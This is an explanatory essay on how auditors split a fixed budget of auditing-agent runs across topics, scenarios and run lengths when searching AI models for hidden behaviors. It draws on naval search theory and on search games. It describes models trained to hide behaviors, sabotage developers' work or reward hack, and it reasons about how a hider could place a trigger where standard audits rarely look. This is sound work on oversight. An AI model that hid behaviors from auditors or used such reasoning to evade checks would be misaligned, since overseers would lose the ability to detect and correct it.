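# Dividing a Fixed Auditing Budget Among Independent Searches for Hidden AI Behaviors

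## What is the auditor trying to find, and what does the budget buy?

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI model, called the target model, for hidden or unintended behaviors. A hidden behavior is a tendency that the target model does not reveal when asked and that ordinary use may not show. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have such tendencies. One gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and treats everyone else normally. Another inserts coded messages about the welfare of AI systems into its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

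An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates a target model on its own. It sends the model messages, reads the replies, uses any other tools the auditor has supplied, forms a guess and tests it. Each investigation is called a run and starts with no knowledge of the others. An auditor with suspicions about a model can easily launch ten runs or a thousand, so the limits are money, computing power and the time of the people who read the results. The auditor must choose where to direct the runs, how long each one lasts, and how much of the budget to reserve for checking the findings.

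Depth is the budget given to one run. Auditors measure it in conversation turns, dollars, or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent continues until it has written 25,000 tokens. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that began at Anthropic, stops after 30 turns by default, according to *Running Audits*, a guide from Meridian Labs, which now helps develop the tool.

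Detection probability, p, is the chance that one run of a given depth finds a behavior that is present. It varies with the auditor configuration (the agent's underlying model, instructions and tools) and with what counts as finding the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent end a run with up to ten candidate behaviors, and score the run as a success if a language model decides that any of them matches the true one. Accepting only one answer would give a lower p from the same conversations.

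p can be very different from how often the behavior occurs. An agent chooses its own prompts, so it can provoke a behavior that ordinary use almost never does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work. Their auditing agent drew out sabotage even from models that committed flagrant sabotage in under 1% of tests on ordinary users' coding sessions. p can also be low for a behavior that occurs often, because the agent has to recognize the behavior as well as see it. One AuditBench model grows steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on. Agents that had summaries describing exactly this wrongly answered that the behavior was sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user.

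### Auditing games

Nobody can measure p on a model whose behaviors are unknown. If a run on an ordinary commercial model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behavior, or the run may have missed one. An auditing game removes that doubt. One team deliberately trains a behavior into a model (a planted behavior), and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score every attempt.

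Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed such games as a way to validate audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and ran the first one with four teams of human researchers. The target model had a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three teams found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed had only API access, meaning it could send messages and read replies, while a successful team could also examine the model's weights and training data. Three out of four is a poor estimate of any detection probability because it comes from four attempts at one behavior by teams with different access.

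The same people also couldn't play again, because they now knew the answer. In its 2025 account of its first auditing agents, Anthropic adds that human auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible. Agents avoid both problems. Researchers can start the same agent from the same state as many times as their budget allows, and the share of runs that succeed is an estimate of p. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool set, on a benchmark of 56 models. Sixteen runs are enough to distinguish an easy behavior from a hard one, but too few to distinguish a hard behavior from one the agent can't find, because if p is 0.1, all sixteen runs fail about 19% of the time.

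Planted behaviors may not resemble the ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that emerged diffusely. This problem pushes measured detection probabilities up. Their models also kept whatever quirks the original model had, so an agent can report a real oddity and still lose the game, which pushes the measured probabilities down. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates for an auditor who relies on these probabilities.

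### What the budget pays for

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text describing the kind of scenario to build, and spends tokens on three models: the auditing agent, the target model, and a judge that scores the transcript. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 717,000 tokens per run, of which the auditing agent used 65%, the judge about 19% and the target model 15%. "Run" appears to mean one pass through a set of eight scenarios, in which case a single conversation would use around 90,000 tokens. Meridian Labs advises against using a cheaper auditing agent to save money, calling a weak auditor the most common cause of disappointing audits.

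A long run costs more per turn than a short one, because the agent rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total reading in a run of k turns is proportional to k(k+1)/2. That is 465 units for 30 turns and 120 for 15, so two runs of 15 turns need about half the reading of one run of 30. Providers reduce this cost by charging less for cached text, which the model has already processed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists $5 per million fresh input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.50 per million cached ones, and reports an average cost of about $0.60 per audit. Those audits inspect benchmark tasks rather than models, so the $0.60 figure is only an order-of-magnitude guide to the cost of auditing a model.

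Sixty cents adds up over a full run. Petri's full default set has more than 170 seed instructions at up to 30 turns each, and Meridian Labs warns in *Inspect Petri* that one pass over one target model takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend." To reduce costs, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used a random 50 of 149 suitable seed instructions in its experiments.

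The auditor can also spend money on raising p, through better tools or deeper access to the target model, instead of on more runs. One recent method finetunes a limited number of the target model's parameters on a small fixed dataset, which brings out hidden behaviors even when nobody knows what triggers them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this avoids the resource-intensive search over prompts in controlled settings, but leaves the comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

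The budget also pays for human review. Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind game with five models, three of them saboteurs. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, and one human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict. That is less than four seconds per transcript, so the auditor read only some of those with the most worrying scores, and still classified all five models correctly. Petri's own summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though it had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two. If the money for those two hours had gone to more runs instead, Petri would probably have produced more transcripts, but its reports and scores would still have missed the same two saboteurs.

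### The simplest detection curve

Suppose that the behavior is present and that each run finds it with probability p. One run misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs fail independently, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

D(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The detection curve for independent runs plots the probability of detection against n, the number of runs. If each run has probability p = 0.1 of finding the behavior, ten runs all miss with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which leaves a 65% chance of detection. To reach 95%, the auditor needs 29 runs, the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05.

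| Detection probability of one run | Runs for 50% | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |

For small p, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/p runs. Returns diminish quickly, since an extra run matters only if every earlier one missed. At p = 0.1, the first run adds ten percentage points, the eleventh adds 3.5, and the thirtieth adds about half a point. If a run costs c and reading its report costs r, a budget B pays for B/(c + r) runs, so a longer report lowers the chance of detection just as a more expensive run does.

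The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that p is the same for every behavior, which is false. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Whenever p varies, putting its average into the formula overestimates the chance of detection for any plan of two or more runs. For example, suppose half of all behaviors have p = 0.2 and the other half are unreachable, with p = 0. The average is 0.1, so the formula predicts that ten runs will detect a randomly chosen behavior 65% of the time. The actual rate is 45%, and no number of runs can raise it above 50%.

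The other assumption is that runs fail independently. In some audits this is reasonable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises, treats separate calls as independent and so counts its budget in calls. Runs of an auditing agent have much more in common than short, fixed queries do. They share a model, a set of instructions and a stock of opening questions, so a habit that makes one run miss the behavior will tend to make the others miss it too. Repetition still helps. When Anthropic pooled many runs of an agent, the agent's success rate in the game of Marks and colleagues rose from 13% to 42%. But an auditor cannot predict the size of the gain from the formula alone.

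### Four goals, four plans

The curve gives the chance that at least one run finds one particular behavior. An auditor may want something else from the same money.

In the first case, the auditor suspects a specific behavior, such as a model favoring Russia's interests when it discusses policy (another of the AuditBench behaviors). This auditor can focus every run on conversations about policy and stop at the first confirmed success, which takes ten runs on average when p = 0.1.

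A developer deciding whether to release a model may be content to find one serious hidden behavior, since that is enough to delay the release. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to find as many as possible. Suppose a model has five hidden behaviors, and each run independently finds one of them with probability 0.3 and each of the other four with probability 0.02. Ten runs have a 99% chance of finding at least one behavior, but on average they find only 1.7 of the five. Nearly all of the 99% comes from the easy behavior, which ten runs would find 97% of the time. So an auditor who needs only one finding should keep using whatever method finds easy behaviors, while an auditor who wants a full list should change methods after finding the easy one, since finding it again adds nothing. For the broader task, Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.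 It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors and left many suspicious-looking transcripts for a person to review.

Estimating how often a known behavior occurs requires no search. The auditor repeats suitable scenarios and takes the average. If the behavior occurs in a fraction q of n independent conversations, the standard error is the square root of q(1 − q)/n. For q = 0.1 and 100 conversations, that is three percentage points, and halving it takes 400 conversations. Many short conversations work better for this than a few long investigations. Meridian Labs offers a separate tool for this purpose, Petri Bloom, which can repeat each scenario several times and reports the mean score by default, or the maximum if the user chooses. The mean is the right measure of frequency, but it is unsuitable for a search because it would obscure a single damning transcript out of five, which is what the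 auditor is looking for.

Repetition helps most reliably with this kind of measurement. Gautam and colleagues found that a well-behaved model's safety score after one run was, on average, 8.3 points (out of 100) from its ten-run score. After nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though it shrank partly because those nine runs were among the ten. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access to the model in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. But access to the model's internals decided the outcome when the task was to catch a developer passing off false responses as the model's own.

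## How should runs be divided among the places where a behavior might be?

At p = 0.1, 29 runs give a 95% chance of detection, but only if all 29 are in the right place. A model that favors Russia's interests will not show it in conversations about tax returns, however many the auditor runs. An auditor who is unsure of the right place has to split the runs among several candidates. The US Navy faced the same problem in the Second World War, when it had to divide patrol aircraft among the areas where German submarines might be.

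Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on antisubmarine warfare for the Navy, wrote up the solution in a confidential 1946 report called *Search and Screening*. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) dates the academic study of search from that report. Koopman published a reworked version of its chapter on dividing effort in *The Theory of Search* (1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists later uses of the theory, including the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken submarine Scorpion in 1968.

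### The random-search formula

Koopman first worked out how the chance of detection grows as a searcher spends more effort in one area. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a simple derivation. Suppose a lost object lies motionless in a region of area A and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. An aircraft flies a path of length L and detects the object if and only if it lies within a strip of width W along the path.

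Now cut the path into n short pieces, and suppose that the pieces fall independently of one another. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so it misses the object with probability 1 − WL/(nA). All n pieces miss with that probability multiplied by itself n times, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows. If x is the effort (here the length of the path) and a is the rate at which effort covers the region (here W/A), then

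detection = 1 − e^(−ax)

This is the detection curve for independent runs in another form, because (1 − p)^n equals e^(−an) when a = −ln(1 − p). For p = 0.1, the rate a is 0.105, and for smaller p, a and p are practically equal. So an auditor can read x as the number of runs and a as roughly the chance that one run finds a behavior when it looks in the right place.

When the aircraft has swept an area equal to the whole region (ax = 1), it has only a 63% chance of having found the object, because its path crosses itself and second looks at the same spot are wasted. The same aircraft flying evenly spaced parallel tracks would find the object with certainty. The Coast Guard therefore treats the random formula as a lower bound for organized searches, although it recommends the formula when navigation errors are as large as the width of the swept strip. Auditing runs that share no information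 are like the random search, since the fortieth run may repeat the third run's questions.

### The best division

Suppose that the behavior is in one of several places. Let w_i be the prior chance that it is in place i, meaning the auditor's estimate before the search, and let a_i be the rate there. If the auditor spends x_i runs in place i and has X runs in total, the problem is to choose the x_i that maximize

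D = Σ w_i (1 − e^(−a_i x_i)), with Σ x_i = X and no x_i below zero

A little more effort in place i raises D by w_i a_i e^(−a_i x_i) per unit. If this return is higher in one place than in another, the auditor gains by moving effort from the second to the first, which lowers the return in the first and raises it in the second. The gains stop when every place that receives any effort has the same return, λ. A place whose return is no better than λ even before anyone has searched it should receive nothing. This gives

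x_i = (1/a_i) ln(w_i a_i / λ) if w_i a_i is greater than λ, and x_i = 0 otherwise

and the auditor picks the λ that makes the x_i add up to X.

After x_i unsuccessful runs in place i, w_i e^(−a_i x_i) of the prior chance remains there. Multiplying this by a_i gives the return, which is the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds. So the rule is to search wherever the current chance of success per unit of effort is highest. The Coast Guard pictures the prior as a hill. The search lowers the peak to the level of the ground around it, making a small plateau, and then widens and lowers the plateau until the effort runs out. Ground still below the plateau at that point is never searched.

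*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) gives the exact threshold for two places. In the notation above, the first place gets no runs if w_1 a_1 ≤ w_2 a_2 e^(−a_2 X). The right-hand side shrinks as the budget grows, so a place that should get no runs under a small budget may deserve some under a larger one.

An auditor shouldn't always start with the place where a behavior is most likely to exist. Suppose an auditor gives a 50% chance to a behavior that appears only when the model uses software tools, at a rate of 0.02 per run, and a 30% chance to one that appears in ordinary chat, at a rate of 0.1 per run. The first run has a 0.01 chance of finding the behavior if spent on tool use and a 0.03 chance if spent on chat. The return from chat falls with each run but stays above 0.01 for eleven runs, so the first eleven should all go to chat.

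### What counts as a place in an audit

A place in an audit is a set of circumstances that the auditor can direct a run toward, such as a topic, a type of scenario, a kind of user or a tool. Whether an AuditBench model shows its hidden behavior can depend on the topic (for the model that favors Russia's interests), the user (for the one that flatters Anthropic's researchers) or the scenario (for the one that inserts coded messages). In Petri, seed instructions direct each run to a place, so an auditor who runs the default set once divides the runs evenly among more than 170 places, perhaps without considering any other split.

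The auditor has to judge the prior from the model's training data, the behaviors found in earlier models, and users' complaints. In 1986, Richardson listed constructing a prior from conflicting opinions among the field's unsolved problems. The division of runs depends only on the relative sizes of the w_i. If there is an even chance that the model has no hidden behavior, every w_i and λ are halved, and the x_i stay the same. If the model may have several behaviors, the auditor can replace w_i with the expected number of behaviors in place i, and the formula then maximizes the expected number found.

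Suppose three places have prior chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a rate of 0.1 per run in each, and 20 runs to divide among them. A run in the first place is initially twice as likely to find a behavior as a run in the second, so the first 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, runs should go there. The rest should be split equally between those two places, which gives about 13.5 runs to the first, 6.5 to the second and none to the third. The chance of an undetected behavior is then 0.156 in each of the first two places, still above the 0.1 in the third. The third place should get runs only when the budget exceeds about 29.

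| Plan | Runs in each place | Found if in first place | Found if in second | Found if in third | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 13.5, 6.5, 0 | 74% | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| In proportion to the prior | 12, 6, 2 | 70% | 45% | 18% | 57% |
| Everything in the first place | 20, 0, 0 | 86% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Even split | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The even split finds the behavior ten percentage points less often than the best division. Dividing the runs in proportion to the prior falls less than two points short of the best, and it gives some chance of finding the behavior in the third place. In the Coast Guard's examples too, divisions near the best one succeed about equally often. When half of the probability lay in a central square covering about a third of the area, a random search spread over the whole area succeeded 39% of the time, and the same effort concentrated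 in half of the area succeeded 38% of the time. An auditor whose prior is a rough guess should not spend much effort calculating the exact best division, and has good reason to put a couple of runs where the formula would put none.

The best division also changes if a correct guess counts as success. In an auditing game, the auditor knows that a behavior has been planted somewhere and can guess where if the search finds nothing. Richardson reports Joseph Kadane's result that, in many cases, the searcher should skip the most likely place, search the others, and guess the most likely place if nothing turns up. In the example, that means about 15.5 runs in the second place and 4.5 in the third. The auditor then names the right place 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the 13.5 and 6.5 division followed by a guess. This strategy is a bad way to audit a product, though, because a developer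 can't repair a behavior that the auditor has only guessed at.

### When detection does not follow the exponential law

The exponential formula suits aircraft searching the sea, but Engler mentions oil exploration as a field where it fails. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, solved the problem without assuming a particular form for the detection function. The rule of equal returns still holds: w_i b_i′(x_i) must be the same in every place that receives effort, where b_i(x) is the chance of finding the behavior with effort x when it is in place i, and b_i′ is the slope of b_i.

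For curves with steadily diminishing returns, a division is the best one if it meets this condition and gives nothing to places with lower returns. For other curves, such a division may be the worst. Suppose a behavior is equally likely to be in either of two places, and one unit of effort in the right place finds it 2% of the time, while two units find it 20% of the time. An auditor who puts one unit in each place finds the behavior 2% of the time. An auditor who puts both units in one place, chosen by a coin toss, finds it 10% of the time. The even split still meets the condition, because the two places are alike. A detection curve can have this shape when the early effort only prepares for what comes later, as may happen within a single long run. Separate runs that start fresh, each with the same chance of success, always have diminishing returns.

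Garnaev (2000) studied searches in which the chance of detection in place i is α_i(1 − e^(−a_i x)), with α_i below 1, so that even unlimited effort can miss. In an audit, this describes a place where the agent's tools can't reach some of the possible behaviors. Because α_i always multiplies w_i, a place where the agent could find at most half of the possible behaviors should get the same number of runs as an otherwise identical place that is half as likely. If the agent could find only half of the possible behaviors in the first place in the example, the best plan would be ten runs in each of the first two places, and the chance of detection would fall from 59% to 38%.

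### Searching one run at a time

An auditor can't do 6.5 runs, so the allocation has to use whole numbers. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the version of the problem with whole looks, which is called Blackwell's problem after the statistician David Blackwell. A target is in one of several boxes. A look in box j takes time t_j and finds the target with probability q_j if it is there, so a searcher may overlook it and have to come back. The searcher wants to minimize the expected time to find the target.

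The m-th look in box j is the successful one with probability w_j (1 − q_j)^(m−1) q_j. Blackwell's rule is to divide this probability by t_j and always take the look with the highest ratio. Lidbetter gives a graphical proof by W. L. Black. The graph of the chance of having found the target against the time spent is a staircase with one step per look. Each step is as wide as the look is long and as high as the look's chance of success. The expected search time is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at 1.

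A sloping line from corner to corner of each step cuts off a triangle. The triangles have the same total area in every order of search, since any sensible search keeps returning to every box until it finds the target. Only the area above the sloping lines depends on the order, and it is smallest when the steepest lines come first. The searcher can always follow that order, because each look in a box has a smaller chance of success than the one before it.

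If each run in the right place succeeds with probability 0.1 and all runs cost the same, Blackwell's rule puts the first seven runs of the example in the first place. It then alternates between the second place and the first. After 20 runs, the first place has had 13 and the second 7, which is the earlier answer rounded. The third place gets its first run at run 30. After every run, this order gives the highest chance of detection possible with that number of runs. Richardson calls such a plan uniformly optimal. An auditor who follows it doesn't have to know the final budget, because the division is still the best possible if the money runs out early.

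If a run in a simulated code repository costs five times as much as a chat, it has to be five times as likely to succeed to be chosen first. When costs are unequal, the rule can leave a remainder too small to pay for the next run, but this matters little when the budget covers many runs. The same kind of rule solves a well-known problem about choosing which gambling machine to play. According to *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023), Blackwell's solution is equivalent to a Gittins index policy, which gives each option a score based only on its own history and always chooses the option with the highest score.

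### Does it help to replan after a failure?

Suppose the auditor plans only the first ten of the twenty runs. The best division is about 8.5 in the first place and 1.5 in the second. If all ten find nothing, the first two places become equally likely, at 42% each, and the third rises to 16%. The best division of the remaining ten runs is then five in each of the first two places. The totals are 13.5 and 6.5, the same as if the auditor had planned all twenty at the start.

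Koopman had already noticed that making the best use of each installment of effort can also make the best use of the total. Dobbie (1963), in *Search theory*, found conditions under which this property holds and used it to derive nearly all of the known results about dividing effort. The exponential law meets those conditions. Richardson states more generally that the property holds for a stationary target and a detection function with diminishing returns. With other detection functions it can fail. Suppose a behavior is equally likely to be in either of two places. If it is in the first, one unit of effort there finds it 2% of the time and two units find it 20% of the time. If it is in the second, each unit there has a 5% chance of finding it. An auditor who receives two units one at a time and makes the best use of each puts both in the second place and finds the behavior about 5% of the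 time. An auditor who plans both units together puts them in the first place and finds it 10% of the time.

The result is useful for anyone who gets a budget in installments, but early runs can still give an auditor reason to change the plan. The mathematics assumes that a failed search reveals only that it failed, as when an aircraft flies over empty water. A run that fails to identify a behavior may still leave something odd in the transcript, and failures can also show that the auditor misjudged the rates.

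The Coast Guard adds another exception. A raft adrift between Miami and the Bahamas will reach the open Atlantic within a few days, and currents there will spread out its possible locations. The searchers should therefore accept worse odds on some days to find it before it leaves the strait. This exception applies to an audit only if the developer is still training the model during the audit, since a model with fixed weights doesn't change.

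### If the behavior may have been placed to avoid the search

So far the prior has assumed that where a behavior is hidden doesn't depend on how auditors search. But someone who plants a behavior may know how auditors work. A person who corrupts the training data could choose a trigger that the standard scenarios never test, and the team that sets an auditing game may try to make it hard. Relying on a prior is dangerous against such an opponent, who can choose the place the prior treats as unlikely. In the example, the best division never finds a behavior in the third place.

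The cautious alternative is to maximize the chance of detection in the worst place. The chance of a miss in place i is e^(−a_i x_i), so the opponent will choose the place where a_i x_i is smallest. The auditor can improve on that only by taking runs from places where a_i x_i is larger, and should continue until it is the same everywhere. Since the x_i must add up to X,

x_i = X (1/a_i) / Σ (1/a_j), and the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−X / Σ (1/a_j)) wherever the behavior is

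Nakai (1988) proved in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria* that this is the solution of the game and that the opponent's best reply has the same form. The hider should choose place i with probability proportional to 1/a_i. This makes w_i a_i equal in all places, so the searcher has no reason to prefer starting in any one of them.

When the rates are equal, the minimax division is an even split, which guarantees the 49% chance of detection in the table wherever the behavior is. When the rates are unequal, the minimax division puts most of the runs in the places where a run is least likely to find the behavior. The next table compares three plans for 20 runs in places with rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The first plan treats the places as equally likely and maximizes the overall chance of detection.

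| Plan | Runs in each place | Found if in easy place | Found if in middle place | Found if in hard place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equal priors | 7.8, 8.7, 3.5 | 79% | 58% | 16% |
| Smallest regret | 5.2, 7.6, 7.1 | 65% | 53% | 30% |
| Minimax | 2.9, 5.7, 11.4 | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The middle row uses an idea from Lidbetter and Lin (2017), *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*. They point out that minimizing the worst-case cost suits a search for an enemy's landmines, but is less suitable when the objects were hidden by nature. A searcher who finds everything in the most expensive box made no mistake, even though the search cost a lot. They suggest minimizing regret, which is the difference between what the search cost and what it would have cost someone who knew where to look. For a fixed number of runs, regret is how much lower the auditor's chance of detection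 is than if they had known the place. With 20 runs, an auditor who knew the place would have a 98%, 86% or 63% chance of detection, depending on the place, and the middle plan's chance is within about 33 percentage points of each.

For a behavior that arose by accident, the minimax plan seems too pessimistic to use for the whole budget, because nobody chose where to hide the behavior. The plan lowers the average chance of detection over the three places from 51% to 44%. The regret plan averages 49% and nearly doubles the chance in the hard place. For a planted backdoor, the minimax plan's guarantee is worth the seven-point drop in the average.

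Research on search games mostly concerns the expected time to find a target through a series of indivisible looks. In the basic game, which J. Bram introduced in 1963, one player hides a target in a box and the other opens boxes until they find it. Lidbetter shows that with n boxes, equal search times and the same detection probability q in each, the expected search lasts n/q − (n − 1)/2 looks if both sides play well. For three places and q = 0.1, that is 29 runs, against ten for an auditor who knows the place. The searcher picks the starting box at random and then cycles through the boxes in a fixed order. The random start keeps the hider from knowing which box comes last, but at such a low detection probability it saves only one run out of thirty, so giving every place its turn matters far more than keeping the order secret.

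When the detection probabilities differ, the game becomes much harder to solve. Choosing each box with a probability proportional to t_j/q_j still makes every box equally attractive at the start, but it may not be the hider's best strategy. In Lidbetter's example with two boxes, a look succeeds half of the time in the first box and 15 times out of 16 in the second. The hider does better to use the first box 79% of the time instead of the 65% given by the formula, but this lengthens the expected search only from 2.46 looks to 2.49. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) cites a numerical finding that the simple strategy is always a decent approximation for two boxes with equal search times. An auditor who needs a plan quickly can use the simple formula.

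An opponent may also hide several behaviors. Lidbetter and Lin solved a version in which looks never miss, every box takes the same effort to search, and each look reveals at most one object. With two objects in two boxes, a searcher who finds the first object should open the same box again with probability 2/3 and otherwise switch. The hider could exploit a searcher who always stayed by separating the objects, or one who always switched by putting them together. Lidbetter notes that little is known about searching for several targets when looks can miss, as an auditor's can.

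### Where a language model is unlike the sea

The theory fits an audit better than a naval search in two respects. Richardson says the cost of moving between regions remained an intractable problem, and the Coast Guard says no aircraft can vary its coverage smoothly to match the probability that the target is below. An auditor can start one run on medical advice and the next on Russian foreign policy at no extra cost.

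The list of places is the weakest part of this approach. Planners of a search at sea can draw a boundary on a chart that should contain the lost ship, but nobody has a comparable map of the circumstances in which a model might misbehave. An auditor can add a place called "everywhere else" and fill it with open-ended runs, but Koopman's rule puts those runs off while the minimax rule favors them. Suppose that "everywhere else" has a prior chance of 0.3 and a rate of only 0.02 per run, since open-ended runs are thinly spread, and that the three places of the example share the other 0.7 in the same proportions as before. Koopman's rule assigns "everywhere else" nothing until the budget passes about 34 runs, whereas the minimax rule assigns it 12.5 of the first 20. No calculation will settle how much to reserve for unlisted places, because their prior and rate are the two numbers an auditor knows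 least about. It is more honest to choose a fixed share of the budget in advance and defend it as a judgment than to use a formula with invented inputs.

Unlike patches of sea, places in an audit also overlap. A conversation has a topic, a user and a set of tools all at once, and a behavior may need a particular combination. With 20 topics, 10 kinds of user and 5 sets of tools, there are 1,000 combinations. Suppose that a behavior appears on one topic with one kind of user, and that a run with both has a 0.1 probability of finding it. If the auditor divides the runs by topic and lets the kind of user vary at random, each run on the correct topic has a probability of only about 0.01. The number of runs needed on that topic for a 95% chance of detection rises from 29 to 299. After 30 runs, the auditor might conclude that the topic is free of the behavior, although those runs had only about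 a 26% chance of finding it.

Finally, one run can search several places. An auditing agent that starts on politics may move on to medical advice, and a scenario about a company's finances can test flattery, deception and tool misuse together. Let a_ij be the rate at which runs of type j find a behavior in place i, and let x_j be the number of runs of type j. The chance of a miss in place i is then e^(−Σ_j a_ij x_j), and the best plan still assigns each run to the type with the highest current chance of success, summed over all the places it searches. The problem still has diminishing returns, so a computer can solve it easily once the auditor has estimated the rates.

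Broad runs can beat the best division of narrow ones. In the example with three places, 20 narrow runs at a rate of 0.1 found the behavior 59% of the time. Twenty broad runs that each cover all three places do just as well without a prior, even if their rate in each place is only 0.045. At a rate of 0.06, they succeed 70% of the time. But if covering three places cuts the rate in each to a third, broad runs are no better than an even split. How much breadth lowers the rate depends on the agent, and an auditor can measure this by trying both kinds of run on models with planted behaviors before choosing the places.

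## When do many short runs beat fewer long ones?

After choosing where to search, an auditor still has to decide how long each run should last. With a budget of 120 turns for conversations about Russian foreign policy, the auditor could hold one run of 120 turns, four of 30 or twenty of 6. A longer run is more likely to find the behavior, but fewer of them fit in the budget.

### The depth rule

Let p(d) be the detection probability of a run of depth d. A budget B pays for B/d runs of that depth. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

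D = 1 − (1 − p(d))^(B/d) = 1 − e^(−B h(d)), where h(d) = −ln(1 − p(d))/d

D rises with h(d) = −ln(1 − p(d))/d, so the best depth is the one that maximizes h(d). The budget only multiplies h(d), so the best depth is the same for a budget of 120 turns as for one of 12,000, apart from rounding to whole runs.

In the random-search formula, −ln(1 − p) is the rate per run, and dividing it by d gives the rate per turn, h(d). When p is small, h(d) is close to p(d)/d, the number of successes per turn. Suppose a 30-turn run finds the behavior 30% of the time. Two 15-turn runs are better if each succeeds more than 16.3% of the time, because two runs at 16.3% have a 30% chance that at least one succeeds.

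The rule also shows when to abandon a run. At the best depth, the chance that the next turn succeeds, given that all earlier turns failed, has fallen to the average rate h(d). Another turn in the same run is worth more than an average turn until that point, after which the auditor does better to start a new run.

If every turn has the same chance of success, h(d) is constant, and the auditor neither gains nor loses by stopping a run and starting another. To prefer short or long runs, the auditor therefore needs a reason to think the chance of success changes during a run.

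### How the chance changes during a run

**Set-up time.** An agent usually needs a few turns to set up a scenario before it can learn anything. Suppose this takes 5 turns, after which the agent finds the behavior at a constant rate a per turn. Then h(d) = a(1 − 5/d), which rises with d, so one long run is best because the agent sets up only once. If a is 0.01, one run of 120 turns finds the behavior 68% of the time, eight runs of 15 find it 55% of the time, and twenty runs of 6 find it 18% of the time.

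**Early commitment to a wrong idea.** Now suppose that only 30% of runs begin on a productive path, meaning that the agent's early ideas are close enough to the truth for further questions to lead to the behavior. The other 70% pursue a wrong idea until they end. After the same 5 turns of start-up, a productive run finds the behavior at a rate of 0.1 per turn, so

p(d) = 0.3 (1 − e^(−0.1(d − 5))) for d above 5

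The table uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate what 120 turns can achieve, first if each run has its own 30% chance of a productive start, and then if all the runs share a single 30% chance, so that either all of them start productively or none do.

| Plan | One run finds it | At least one finds it, separate chances | At least one finds it, one shared chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 120 turns | 30% | 30% | 30% |
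| 2 runs of 60 | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| 4 runs of 30 | 28% | 72% | 30% |
| 8 runs of 15 | 19% | 81% | 30% |
| 12 runs of 10 | 12% | 78% | 30% |
| 20 runs of 6 | 3% | 44% | 26% |

When each run has a separate chance of being on a productive path, the best length is about 15 turns. A run that has found nothing by then has only a 14% chance of being on a productive path, and by turn 30 the chance is about 3%. Most of the later turns in a long run therefore go to a wrong idea. Runs of 6 turns do poorly because five of those turns go to start-up. Between these extremes, the exact length matters little. Dividing the whole budget into equal runs of 10 to 24 turns finds the behavior at least 77% of the time.

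Short runs lose their advantage in the last column, because eight runs that all start on a wrong path together are no better than one. Real runs probably fall between the two columns, so an auditor has to find out how often runs fail together before relying on the 81%.

Turns are also an imperfect measure of cost. If starting a run and reading its report cost as much as five turns, the best depth in the example rises from 15 turns to 18. Rereading the conversation lowers the best depth. It falls to 9 turns if the auditor pays full price for all the text the agent rereads at every turn, and for nothing else. If cached text costs a tenth as much as fresh text, it is about 11. In every case the auditor should divide −ln(1 − p(d)) by the full cost of the run instead of by its number of turns.

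The example also assumes that an agent on a wrong path never leaves it, and the advantage of short runs depends mostly on this assumption. If such an agent instead has a 2% chance per turn of moving to a productive path, one run of 120 turns finds the behavior 91% of the time, compared with 89% for eight runs of 15 turns. Even slow recovery from mistakes therefore removes the advantage of short runs. Better instructions might help agents recover using fewer turns than repeated restarts would.

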